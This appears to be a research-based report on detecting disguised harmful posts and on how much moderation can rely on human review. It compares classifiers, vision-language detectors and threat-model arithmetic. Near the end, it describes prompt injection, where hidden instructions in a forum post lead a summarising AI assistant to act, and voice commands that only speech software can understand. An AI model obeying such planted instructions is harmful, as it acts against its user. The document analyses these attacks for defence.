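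The classifier already flagged too much harmless content, including 85.5% of the harmless posts in one Polish set. Another classifier in the same comparison, Qwen3Guard-Gen, detected 98.5% of the 520 harmful requests. But Górski and colleagues cite an earlier test on real user traffic, where only a few percent of messages were harmful and just 11.4% of Qwen3Guard-Gen's flags were correct.

### Training on disguised examples

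Another remedy is to train the classifier on disguised posts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, did this for Korean, whose letters combine into syllable blocks that writers can alter in many readable ways. Language experts identified patterns in disguised reviews on travel sites, and the researchers turned these patterns into rules. They applied the rules to 2,294 pairs of sentences, one harmless and one toxic, to make three disguised versions of each pair.

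A multilingual classifier trained only on the plain sentences had an F1 score of 95 out of 100 on plain text and 54 on disguised text. When trained on the disguised sentences instead, it scored 96 on plain text and 90 on disguised text.

The harmless sentences were disguised too, so the classifier couldn't do well in the test just by learning to flag odd spelling, which would wrongly flag many harmless posts on a forum full of typing mistakes. But the test had as many toxic sentences as harmless ones, so we can't tell how many false flags the classifier would produce on a platform where toxic posts are rare.

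The same rules produced both the training and test sentences. Lee and colleagues tried some of their models on 144 disguised reviews written by real people, but the task was to restore the original text, not to detect toxicity. Training helped there too, although the models generally reproduced the wording less well than on the artificial examples.

People are still much better than models at restoring disguised text. Three native speakers scored 82 out of 100 for how closely their wording matched the original. A small model trained for the task scored 36, and GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 53 on a similar set after seeing five examples. Both models are now old. The results suggest that a classifier can detect a toxic sentence without being able to restore its original wording.

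Fine-tuning also helped image models read hidden words in the CamHarmTI tests, though again the test pictures resembled the training ones. Better results on familiar material don't guarantee better results on new disguises. When Górski and colleagues changed how their classifier combined information from the words in a text, its score rose from 0.911 to 0.914 on data like its training data but fell from 0.699 to 0.606 on the unfamiliar chatbot requests. A platform that chose its models by how well they reproduced past moderation decisions could likewise choose one that does worse on new disguises.

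### Switching off part of a classifier

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tried to repair classifiers by looking for weak points in their attention heads. These are small components of a language model that each control how much information it takes from other words in the text. The researchers swapped words in posts until a classifier changed its answer, then switched off its attention heads one at a time to see which were responsible.

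In a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model with 144 attention heads, switching off a single head raised accuracy on altered online comments by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. Accuracy on ordinary comments fell by no more than 0.6 points. In Llama Guard 2, a larger safety model, switching off one head raised accuracy on altered statements about minority groups by 37.3 points. The abstract implies that accuracy on ordinary text fell just as little in Llama Guard 2, but according to the paper's limitations section, nobody measured this.

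Accuracy started near zero because Furniturewala and Zubiaga kept only the alterations that had fooled the classifier. For RoBERTa, that was about a third of the comments they tried. Many of these were harmless comments that the classifier now labeled toxic, and correcting those doesn't help a platform catch disguised abuse.

In the paper's appendix, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic comments in the test.

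| RoBERTa, online comments | 10% of comments toxic | 90% of comments toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy on altered comments | 87.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Loss of accuracy on unaltered comments | 1.7 points | 36.9 points |

The results in between fall almost on a straight line. If we extend that line to a test with only toxic comments, the gain on altered comments is close to zero and the loss on unaltered ones is about 41 points. Switching off the heads mostly made the classifier more likely to label any comment harmless. The loss looks small when few comments are toxic, but a platform that switched off the heads would miss many plain insults and catch almost no additional disguised ones.

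The remedy worked better on the statements about minority groups, which a language model had written. RoBERTa's gain on these grew with the share of toxic statements, reaching 38.4 points when that share was 90%, with no loss on unaltered statements. But adding altered statements to the training data brought accuracy on altered statements to 58.9%, compared with 29.8% for switching off two heads.

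The gains also varied by target group, from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 100 points for comments about people with learning disabilities, although the second figure comes from fewer than 30 examples. The study is weak evidence about altered spelling or layout because its alterations replaced whole words and relied on access to the classifier's internal workings, which an ordinary member of the gardening forum doesn't have.

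### Judging the post as a picture

Text models lose visual cues such as colour and position, but a platform can restore them by rendering the post as it would appear on a screen and giving that image to a vision-language model along with the text. If the bold letters in a paragraph about compost spell "turnip", the model at least has a chance to detect the word.

The best models read ordinary text in pictures as well as people do. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98.1 on text recognition, and people scored 98.0.

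A model that can read small characters can still miss a larger word they form. In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) showed eight models pictures of harmful words in large letters made of small characters, each at ten sizes. They could analyse 62 combinations of model and drawing style. In 37 of these, the models detected significantly fewer words as the pictures got larger, and no combination showed a significant increase. The small characters are legible in a large picture, and a model tends to read them and miss the word they form.

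Hua and West asked the models whether each picture's mood was positive, negative or neutral, and counted "negative" as a detection. In one example, a model read the text correctly but called it neutral, which counted as a miss. They used only 20 English and 20 Chinese words, all of them harmful, so the study gives no false positive rate. The trend with size is therefore more convincing than any particular detection rate.

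Platforms can't solve the problem by shrinking every image. Hua and West found no single size that suited every model, and in earlier tests with harmless phrases, thumbnails revealed shaded letters but erased thin ones. *Look Where Camouflage Breaks* (2026), a paper on finding camouflaged objects, describes a similar problem with smoothing. Some smoothing makes an object stand out from its background, but too much erases its outline. A moderation system may therefore need to analyze the same image in several ways.

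### Adaptive View Retrieval

Chen and Soydaner built their detector, Adaptive View Retrieval, around this idea. It works as follows.

1. The system makes seven views of a picture: the original, one with stronger contrast, one that emphasises outlines, three that separate foreground from background in different ways, and one that is heavily blurred.
2. It makes the same seven views of every message in a library of known slurs and symbols.
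3. CLIP, an existing image model, turns each view into a list of numbers. The system uses these to measure how similar each view of the picture is to the matching view of each known message.
4. A trained component gives each view a weight that depends on the picture. The weights add up to 1.
5. The system multiplies each similarity by its weight and adds up the results. The known message with the highest total is its best guess at what the picture contains.
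6. Another trained component uses the weighted views to decide whether the picture is harmful or harmless. It doesn't see the guess from step 5, although the system learns both tasks together.

If the garden photograph had only two views, the original might have a weight of 0.2 and the blurred one a weight of 0.8. If "turnip" has a similarity of 0.2 in the original and 0.9 in the blurred view, its total is 0.76 (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9). If "parsnip" has 0.5 and 0.4, its total is 0.42, so the system picks "turnip". With equal weights, the totals would be much closer, at 0.55 and 0.45.

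Chen and Soydaner tested the system on the hateful illusions and harmless digits that Qu and colleagues created. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful pictures the system flagged and the share of harmless ones it passed.

| Version of the system | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single filter, without training | At most about 60% |
| Trained on the original view only | 79.5% |
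| Seven views with equal weights | 89.1% |
| Seven views with learned weights | 93.2% |

The full system flagged 95.9% of harmful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless digits. On a harder subset, with only the faintest hateful messages and all the digits, its balanced accuracy was 92.6%. Most of the improvement came from training and the additional views. The learned weights added about four points, but the full system's results varied by about three points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

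Passing 90.6% of harmless digits means wrongly flagging 9.4%. If a platform had 100,000 pictures, 100 of them with hidden hateful messages, those rates would produce about 96 correct flags and 9,391 false ones, so only 1% of the flags would be right. The real share could be much higher, because ordinary photographs look far less like hidden slurs than hidden digits do. But the test didn't include ordinary photographs, so we don't know how often the system would flag them.

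The system also depends on its library. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of answers, it lets a platform add a newly discovered slur without retraining everything, but someone has to discover the slur first. If the forum's library contains "turnip" and a member hides "neeps" in the hedges, the system has no matching entry. Chen and Soydaner say that it isn't suited to discovering unknown messages and does worse on unfamiliar families of symbols. It can also miss known messages, and in one case it misclassified a faint hate symbol as a digit and passed the picture.

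Chen and Soydaner also trained the system to recognise harmless hidden items from lists of ten. It was more accurate than people on clothes (85.5% to 74.6%) and animals (97.6% to 93.0%), and slightly less accurate on digits (96.0% to 96.7%), although Chen and Soydaner write at one point that it did better on all three. So software can match people at finding hidden shapes when it is given the possible answers.

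On 112 pictures with hidden text or objects, a small vision-language model got 17.0% correct with the original view and 98.2% with all seven views. Chen and Soydaner counted a picture as correct if any one of the views gave the right answer. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because a platform that got different answers from the seven views wouldn't know which one to believe.

All 112 of those pictures also had something hidden in them. A model that expects a hidden message may report one that isn't there. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) describes models that report classic optical illusions even in pictures altered to remove them. It attributes this partly to training data in which almost every picture that looks like an illusion is one. *ControlTrace* (2026), which presents another method for finding hidden content, includes pictures with nothing hidden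 and lets the model answer "none". A platform would need to test such a detector on far more pictures with nothing hidden before letting it remove posts.

### How much the strongest models can see

It is hard to say how well the strongest models of late 2026 would detect disguised harmful content. Rasheed and colleagues measured 34 visual abilities, but not the ability to find hidden messages. GPT-6 Astra matched people at reading text but scored lower than people on visual recognition (77.0 vs. 98.9) and on telling similar things apart (86.1 vs. 96.5).

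Slightly older models had more serious trouble with tasks such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, the best of the six models tested, while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the problems involved harmful content, but the results are evidence that a model can read and reason very well and still miss what a person can plainly see.

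In the earlier tests with harmless phrases, the models could recognise the shaded letters once someone gave them thumbnails. This part of the gap could therefore close quickly if future models learn to shrink or blur suspicious pictures themselves.

Models already outperform people at some visual tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports one case, based on tests of 19 models in June and July 2026. People may be easier to outperform at that task than at reading, because most people have years of practice at reading and very little at spotting artificial faces.

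### The lesson of CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Early ones showed distorted letters that people could read and software couldn't, which is much the same gap that disguised text relies on. By 2014, Google had reported that software could solve even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Many sites switched to other tests, such as picking out photographs of traffic lights, or to watching how visitors behaved.

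This history is good evidence that the gap between people and machines in reading distorted text can close. CAPTCHA designers faced the same limit as people who disguise posts, since they could add distortion only until human readers gave up. But when one gap closed, designers looked for another. Chen and Soydaner cite IllusionCAPTCHA, a 2025 proposal by Ding and colleagues that uses visual illusions.

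Moderation is also harder for software than solving CAPTCHAs. A program that solves one CAPTCHA in three can try again when it fails, and every CAPTCHA contains an answer. A moderation system has to find the few posts that contain a hidden message among millions that don't, and a platform can't accept false alarms on even a small share of those millions.

### What a platform can afford to run on every post

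A platform may not use the best available model to check every post. Suppose it receives 2 billion posts a day. At a hundredth of a cent per post, checking them all would cost $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year. At one cent per post, it would cost $7.3 billion a year. These prices are only illustrative, but they show why a method that works in a study of a few thousand pictures may be too expensive to run on everything users upload.

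Correcting spelling takes very little computing power and no training. Training a classifier on disguised examples costs money once but doesn't make it more expensive to run. Lee and colleagues found that small classifiers trained this way came close to GPT-4.1 at detecting toxic Korean text, and sometimes beat it. For disguises a platform already knows, a small specialised model may therefore be nearly as good as a large general one.

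Pictures take more computation, and Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that processing seven views takes more than processing one. The platform could process its library once and store the results, but it would still have to process seven views of every new picture. CLIP is small by current standards, so this might still take less computation than asking a large model to examine the picture once. Chen and Soydaner don't report the computation per picture, so we can't compare the two properly.

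A platform can save money by screening every post with a cheap model and sending only suspicious ones to an expensive model. This has the same problem as human escalation, because the expensive model never receives a disguised post that the cheap one scores as harmless. To catch such posts, the cheap model would also have to look for signs of disguise, such as odd characters or a picture that appears to show something else when blurred. Many harmless posts have those signs too, so the expensive model would have to process more posts and the platform would save less.

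## What should a threat model assume about human review?

A threat model should count human review as a defence only to the extent that a reviewer is likely to see a disguised post before most of the harm is done. Where software decides what people see, disguised content can still be a threat even if they would easily notice it. Some researchers argue that the threat is small because people notice such content so easily, which holds for systems in which a person checks everything.

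### The objection that anyone can see it

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey of ways to fool language software, contains an early version of the objection, which is that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken grammar, so text altered this way would have trouble getting past a real system. On this view, "turn1p" is useful for testing or training a classifier but poses little danger to the gardening forum.

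In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) developed and tested the argument that altered text has to be both valid and natural. Text is valid if people understand it as they would have understood the original, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. Text that fails either requirement wouldn't get past a human check, so they don't consider it a real threat to systems that have one.

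Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 people to read film and service reviews. Nine programs had replaced words in some of these to fool software that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Participants identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered, and they put 28% in a different category from the original. The researchers conclude that existing attacks don't work in practice where people are involved.

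The figures support the objection less than they seem to. Participants had read an explanation of computer-altered text, and half of the reviews they judged one at a time were altered, so guessing would have identified about 50%. They also miscategorised 11% of the unaltered reviews, which leaves about 17 percentage points attributable to the alterations. The study excluded altered spelling, on the grounds that people notice it easily and spelling checkers can reverse it.

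A bigger problem is that most people who notice an alteration can't take the post down. Yang and colleagues point out that where software screens posts before users receive them, an attacker only has to fool the software.

Whether text has to seem natural depends on what its author wants from the reader. Someone who notices odd wording in a phishing email that claims to be from a bank is less likely to trust it and type in a password. An insult doesn't depend on trust, so it can still offend a target who sees that a digit has replaced a letter.

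### Which attackers have to look innocent

Research on fooling software has often assumed that people must not notice the attacker's change to the input. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states this as a requirement. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would have to meet this requirement, and sorted attackers by what each has to achieve.

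| What the attacker must do | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | People involved |
|---|---|---|
| Make a change that people can't distinguish from the original | They found no convincing real case | None |
| Keep particular content intact | Streaming a boxing match illegally | Viewers who want the stream to work |
| Avoid looking suspicious | Wearing a disguise to beat a face-recognition camera | Guards who patrol the area |
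| Deliver some content of a given kind | Sending spam, or posting anything objectionable | Recipients and other users |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone | None |

People who watch the boxing match without paying will put up with a cropped picture or a large border. Gilmer and colleagues say these viewers are colluding with the attacker, whereas the viewers are neutral third parties when someone posts compromising pictures of another person on social media. In both cases the altered content has to remain recognizable, but it doesn't have to look innocent.

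Disguised harmful posts are mostly like these examples and spam. A forum member who wants to insult a particular neighbour has to keep the name and the insult. A member who just wants the word "turnip" on the forum has far more ways to get around the software, because any sentence containing the word will do.

In the face-recognition example, an attacker needs a disguise that looks like a real, uncovered face if guards are watching. If nobody is watching, any object that fools the camera will work. A guard who compares each visitor with the photograph that the system matched is much harder to fool than one who only checks that faces are visible.

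An attack can also fail because the software's mistake leads a person to check the content. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a number plate altered so that a traffic camera misreads it, and argue that the misreading would only guarantee that a person looked at the photograph. "Turn1p" would have the same problem if the forum's software sent posts with odd spelling to a moderator.

Later review is a better defence when someone can undo the damage. In another of their examples, a forger alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who later compares the cheque with the transaction can reverse the payment. But deleting a threat after the recipient has read it doesn't undo the harm.

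Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches, and their failure to find a case that requires an invisible change doesn't prove that none exists. But later work has largely supported their emphasis on practical attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues point to abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics, and call for threat models that account for costs. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues likewise want security research on text to start from real attackers' goals.

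Realistic assumptions can also make an attack harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that real attackers can make obvious changes but must get through a whole system, which is harder than fooling one model. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems. Human review is one of those other parts, so a post that fools a classifier in a laboratory might still reach a moderator on a real platform if something sends it for review.

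In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies would do better to improve the surrounding system than to make their models harder to fool. One of their examples is a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition. Anyone who sees the hat can tell that its wearer is hiding something, so it may attract more scrutiny than a bare face would. This argument is sound for a building with a guard at the door, but it doesn't apply where the only observer is a camera.

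Raff and colleagues also make an economic argument. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and 1% of the items it handles are attacks, all of which succeed. If every error is equally bad, replacing it with a model that resists attacks is worthwhile only if the new model's accuracy is at least 94.05%. They acknowledge that some errors are worse than others. A forum might accept losing one more harmless post in a hundred to stop death threats, but not to keep out something trivial.

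### What the threat model has to state

"Human review" can mean anything from an editor who approves every post to a complaints address that nobody checks. A threat model that relies on it should state seven things.

1. **The intended reader.** Sympathisers, targets and strangers differ in whether they understand a message and whether they would report it. An author may also give some of them help. Qu and colleagues describe hidden messages that become clear with a hint, which sympathisers might have and a moderator might not.
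2. **The reviewer.** This is whoever can remove the post, such as an employee, a contractor, a volunteer or a language model that does the same job.
3. **When review happens.** A decision before publication protects everyone, while one made three days later protects only people who haven't read the post yet.
4. **What triggers it.** The trigger could be every submission, a doubtful score, a report, a random draw or nothing.
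5. **The reviewer's knowledge.** This includes the language, the local codes, the surrounding conversation and whether anyone has said that the post contains something hidden.
6. **The attempt limit.** This is the number of submissions an attacker can make before rate limits, account penalties or human review intervene.
7. **The harm done before removal.** The number of views is a rough measure, but one view by the target of a threat may matter more than a thousand by strangers.

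Researchers can leave some of these out when testing only software. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker sees only the software's decisions and sometimes its confidence scores. The model allows for escalation but omits how long review takes and what the reviewer knows. In Qu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has to evade classifiers and vision-language models but not a human moderator. Both threat models suit their studies, but neither has enough detail to estimate how often a platform would remove a disguised post.

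### Four kinds of human review

Suppose a member of the gardening forum posts "turn1p", and the software gives it a low score. What happens next depends on how the forum uses its moderators.

| Kind of review | Trigger | What the reviewer knows | What limits attempts | Harm before removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | Every submission | The rules, and perhaps little context | A person sees every attempt | None |
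| Escalation of uncertain items | A doubtful score | That the software was unsure | Penalties for posts that software flags or doubts | Usually all of it, because no review takes place |
| After reports | A complaint from a reader | Possibly what the complaint says | Penalties for posts that readers report | Whatever happens before the report and during the wait |
| No routine review | Nothing | Nothing | Automated penalties only | All of it, unless the software acts |

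The objection is strongest when a moderator approves every post before publication. The intended readers can't see a post until it is approved, so whether they would have reported it doesn't matter. The forum still depends on the moderator, who may be tired, unfamiliar with a code or too close to the screen to see the word in the garden photograph. Measurements of how well people recognise disguised content are directly useful in this setting.

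Under escalation, moderators still review posts and remove some of them, but software that sends them 5% of all posts might send them almost none of the disguised ones. A threat model should therefore use the share of disguised posts that reach a person, since the share of all posts could be seriously misleading.

Review triggered by user reports depends mostly on the intended reader, since the target of an insult is far more likely to complain than a willing buyer. Even the target gets limited protection, because they have to read the insult before they can report it. Removing it then keeps other people from seeing it and may lead to a penalty for its author.

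If a platform has no routine human review, the reply to the objection is correct. An example could be a private messaging service that relies on filters and lets users block each other. A recipient may understand a disguised message and block its sender, but the sender can write to someone else.

Most platforms combine several of these arrangements, so a threat model can estimate the chance that a disguised post reaches a reviewer by any route. If reports bring 20% of such posts to a moderator and random checks independently bring 0.1%, the combined chance is 20.08%, because 79.92% (0.8 × 0.999) escape both.

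### How likely removal is

Three quantities give a rough estimate of the chance that a platform removes a disguised post.

- *d* is the detection rate, the share of disguised posts that software flags. The calculation treats every flagged post as removed.
- *q* is the chance that a post the software didn't flag reaches a reviewer.
- *h* is the chance that the reviewer recognises the message and acts on it.

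The software removes a share *d*, which leaves 1 − *d*. Of those, a share *q* reaches a reviewer, who removes a share *h*. The chance of removal is therefore:

*d* + (1 − *d*)*qh*

If *d* is 3% and *h* is 92%, the software removes 300 of 10,000 disguised posts and leaves 9,700. If half of the remaining posts reach a reviewer, reviewers see 4,850 and remove 4,462. Software and reviewers together remove 4,762 posts, or 47.6% of the original 10,000.

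If reviewers see only 0.1% of the remaining posts, roughly the rate in the earlier example of random checks, they see about ten and remove about nine. That raises the total removed from 300, by software alone, to about 309, so the chance of removal is 3.1%. If reviewers see every remaining post, the chance of removal is 92.2%.

The 3% is low but plausible. In tests by Qu and colleagues, the safety checker built into Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, flagged 3.3% of the hidden slurs and phrases and 3.6% of the hidden symbols. The 92%, the best recognition rate that Yang and colleagues measured, is generous for a working reviewer. Using it for *h* also assumes that a reviewer who recognises a message always removes it. A less favourable value is 41%, the share of readable hidden slurs and phrases that Qu and colleagues' expert annotators saw at first glance.

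| Chance that an unflagged post reaches a reviewer | Removal if *h* = 41% | Removal if *h* = 92% | Removal if *h* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 22.9% | 47.6% | 51.5% |
| 100% | 42.8% | 92.2% | 100% |

In the top row, how well reviewers recognise harmful posts makes little difference. Raising *h* from 92% to 100% would remove less than one additional post in 10,000, and even raising it from 0% to 100% would remove only about ten. Raising the software's detection rate from 3% to 4% would remove about 100 additional posts.

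In the bottom row, the same improvement in reviewers' ability to spot disguises would remove 776 more posts, while the extra percentage point of detection would remove only 8, because reviewers would have caught most of those posts anyway. A platform deciding whether to train its moderators to spot disguises therefore needs to know which row describes its situation.

### What the formula assumes

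The calculation assumes that *h* is the same for posts that reach a reviewer and posts that don't, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the software catches nothing and reviewers see half of the disguised posts. Suppose also that half of all disguised posts are obvious to any reviewer and the rest are impossible to recognise. The formula gives a removal rate of 25%, but the true rate is 50% if users report only the obvious posts, and zero if reviewers see only the unrecognisable ones.

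Reports probably raise the true figure, since a person has to recognise a message before reporting it. A threat model should therefore estimate *h* separately for each route, with a higher value for reported posts than for randomly sampled ones.

Whether software and reviewers miss the same posts also matters. Yang and colleagues found a weak relationship between human recognition and software detection, so a single *h* is a fair starting point for human reviewers, but a poor one for a language model reviewer that misses the same posts as the classifier.

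Counting every flagged post as removed is also optimistic, because if the software sends flagged posts to a person instead of deleting them, some will survive that review. The formula also ignores false positives, so a moderator who deleted every post would get a perfect score.

The most serious omission is time, because a post that a moderator removes after a month counts the same as one that never appeared. Suppose software removes its 3% before anyone sees them, and reviewers get to half of the rest after those posts have received three quarters of their eventual views. The platform still removes 47.6% of disguised posts but prevents only about 14% of the views (3% + 44.6% × 0.25).

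### Many attempts and many posts

An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if each post is likely to be removed. If each post independently has a 92.2% chance of removal, there is a 33% chance that at least one of five will stay up. At a removal rate of 47.6%, the chance rises to almost 98%.

With enough attempts, an attacker may not need a disguise. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who submits unaltered examples and hopes the software gets one wrong. If a filter catches 99% of plainly written posts about turnips, a member who submits 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, again assuming the attempts are independent.

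Disguises can work even when an attacker gets only a few attempts. Gilmer and colleagues needed a median of six tries to fool, with a crude alteration, a handwritten-digit model that was unusually resistant to tiny changes. Yang and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker three queries, and it got most messages past the systems they tested. A limit of five attempts, like the one on the gardening forum, wouldn't have stopped that attacker.

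However, failed attempts had no consequences in either test. Yang and colleagues sent their queries to moderation systems through ordinary developer interfaces, with no live platform involved and no account to lose. On a real forum, a failed attempt gives moderators a rule-breaking post and the name of the member who wrote it.

The penalty works only if the platform removes one of the member's posts. At a removal rate of 3.1%, a member who posts "turn1p" five times has about a 15% chance of losing at least one post, while a member who posts it 50 times has about a 79% chance. If a removal prompts a moderator to read the member's other 49 posts, repetition can turn a tiny *q* into a large one.

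This protection disappears if the attacker can start again under another name, so a limit on attempts per account does little to limit attempts per person unless accounts are hard to get. Raff and colleagues suggest barriers such as requiring a credit card at sign-up, so that getting an account takes more effort or risk than fooling the model. These barriers would also keep out some harmless users.

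Large volumes can also help attackers by overwhelming reviewers. Suppose every disguised post gets reported and moderators can review 1,000 reports a day. If they receive 1,000, they see every post, and the removal rate is 92.2%. If they receive 10,000, each post has a 10% chance of review that day, and the rate falls to 11.9%. Moderators who rush through the queue may also recognise fewer messages, which would lower *h*.

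Yang and colleagues warn that moderators' workload and exposure to harmful material grow as automated filters fail more often. But a missed post adds to the moderators' queue only when somebody reports it. A platform could have a short queue because its software works well, or because nobody is reporting what the software misses.

A threat model should distinguish between one person who posts rarely and a group that posts in bulk. Someone who publishes one well-disguised post a month barely adds to moderators' workload, and repetition is unlikely to expose them. A group that publishes thousands of posts can fill the review queue, but its posts may share wording, timing or accounts, and a moderator who connects them can remove them together.

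### When the recipient is an AI system

These calculations all assume that the message is meant for people, so its author has to keep it readable. But the message may instead be meant for an AI system, such as an assistant that summarises the gardening forum for its user. An attacker could try to include an instruction that changes what the assistant does, a technique known as prompt injection. The instruction can work even if people can't understand or see it.

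Gilmer and colleagues discuss an older example in which researchers produced sounds that people couldn't understand but voice assistants interpreted as commands. Follow-up work slightly altered ordinary recordings so that speech software misinterpreted them, though the audio stayed 99% similar to the original. This is the reverse of "turn1p", which is clear to people but obscure to software.

Human review can then fail even if a person checks everything before publication. If reviewers can't perceive the message, *h* is zero and the formula reduces to *d*, the detection rate. If *d* is 3%, the chance of removal is 3% whether reviewers see one post in a thousand or all of them.

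A reviewer might still reject a post that looks strange, since a line of meaningless characters in a paragraph about compost can raise suspicion without being decoded. Dyrmishi and colleagues ask whether text seems natural, which is therefore more relevant here than it is to insults. But suspicion isn't reliable either. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether a listener would find a brief unintelligible noise more suspicious than a nearly normal recording, and conclude that it depends on the setting.

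The threat model also has to account for how quickly harm occurs. A disguised insult does more damage as more people read it, so a moderator who removes it after an hour may still prevent most of the harm. But if an AI assistant reads a disguised post and immediately makes a purchase because of it, that one reading is enough to cause the harm, and a moderator who arrives later can't prevent it.

People may be better placed to check what the system is about to do. The voice attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe works only if the device doesn't confirm the command aloud. A device that announces "Unlocking the front door" alerts anyone in the room, even if nobody understood the sound that caused it. An assistant could similarly ask its user before it spends money or sends a message. This form of human review fails if the user is absent, approves requests without reading them or is asked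 after the system has acted.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, defenders against malicious software often deploy statistical detectors on the assumption that a motivated attacker can fool them. They use the detectors where attackers have little financial reason to evade them, or to send harmful files to the right experts more quickly. The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to assume that it will sometimes read harmful instructions that filters and reviewers missed, and to restrict what it can do without permission.

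## Where should limited human review be spent?

A platform should spend most of its reviewers' time on reported posts and posts that software ranks as probably harmful, because reviewers will find the most rule-breaking there. It should also reserve some time for random checks of posts that software marked safe. Otherwise, a disguise that fools the software can go unnoticed until someone reports it.

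Human reviewers' time is scarce. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), professional moderators at Snapchat took about 18 seconds per post. At that pace, a reviewer working 160 hours a month could read about 32,000 posts, less than 1% of the 4 million.

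### What each kind of review can reveal

| Where the hours go | Mistakes that reviewers can find | Mistakes that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with uncertain scores | Errors close to the software's cut-off | Harmful posts that software confidently scored as safe |
| User reports | Missed posts that a reader recognised and objected to | Missed posts whose readers approved of them or didn't notice |
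| Widely seen posts | Missed posts with large audiences | Missed posts in small groups, or aimed at one person |
| Random posts marked safe | Missed posts of any kind that reviewers can recognise | Missed posts too rare to turn up in the sample, and wrongful removals |
| Appeals | Wrongful removals | Missed posts, unless someone contests a rejected report |

Reviewers find far more hateful posts in the same amount of time if they start with those a classifier scores highest. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, chosen to represent a full day on Twitter (now X) in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful. The classifiers tested couldn't reliably separate hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2% of all tweets.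 In a million tweets, reviewers who read the 32,000 with the highest scores would find about 1,450 hateful ones, compared with about 93 if they read 32,000 at random.

The other half scored lower, and a well-disguised tweet could score lower than almost everything else. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranked tweets by both predicted hatefulness and engagement in the first ten minutes. Even in such a system, a popular post with a very low hate score can rank below the point where reviewers stop. To catch it, a platform would need a separate rule that sends every post above a certain number of views to a person, whatever its score. Some of the harm happens while the platform waits for views to accumulate, but to act earlier it has to guess how popular a post will become. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) treats this uncertainty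 as a central difficulty in deciding which post to review next.

Platforms also choose how much human review to fund. In the simulation, the number of moderators Twitter reported would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. However, extra moderators who work down a ranked list reach last the posts that automated moderation confidently misjudged, so adding review hours alone is an expensive way to find disguised content.

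### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to hand to people and which to handle itself. Many platforms use two fixed thresholds instead, like the gardening forum's 40 and 95. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds don't account for how busy reviewers are. An average score also hides large differences in harm.

Suppose a harmless gardening post does 1 point of good each day it stays up. In group A, 99 of every 100 posts are harmless gardening posts, and one is a threat that does 50 points of harm a day. Leaving the group up does an average of 0.5 points of harm per post, while removing it loses an average of 0.99 points of good, so the software leaves it up. In group B, half the posts do 0.1 points of harm a day and half do 0.1 points of good. The software is much less certain about these posts, but leaving them up or removing them loses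 an average of only 0.05 points per post. Reviewing a post from group A therefore prevents ten times as much loss on average.

Lykouris and Weng model moderation as a repeated process:

1. A post arrives, and the software assigns it to a type based on features such as sensitive words.
2. The software keeps or removes the post, depending on whether posts of that type do more harm than good on average.
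3. It also decides whether to add the post to a queue for human review.
4. When a reviewer is free, the software picks a post from the queue.
5. The reviewer finds out how harmful the post really is and reverses the software's decision if it was wrong. The software learns from the result.

The rule for step 3, called BACID, multiplies the daily loss expected without review by the number of days people will view the post and by a weight the platform sets. The post joins the queue only if the result exceeds the number of posts from the same group already waiting. If people view posts for ten days and the weight is 1, a post from group A joins when fewer than five others from its group are waiting (0.5 × 10 = 5), while a post from group B joins only when no others from its group are waiting. Reviewers then take posts from the group with the longest queue, after adjusting for review time.

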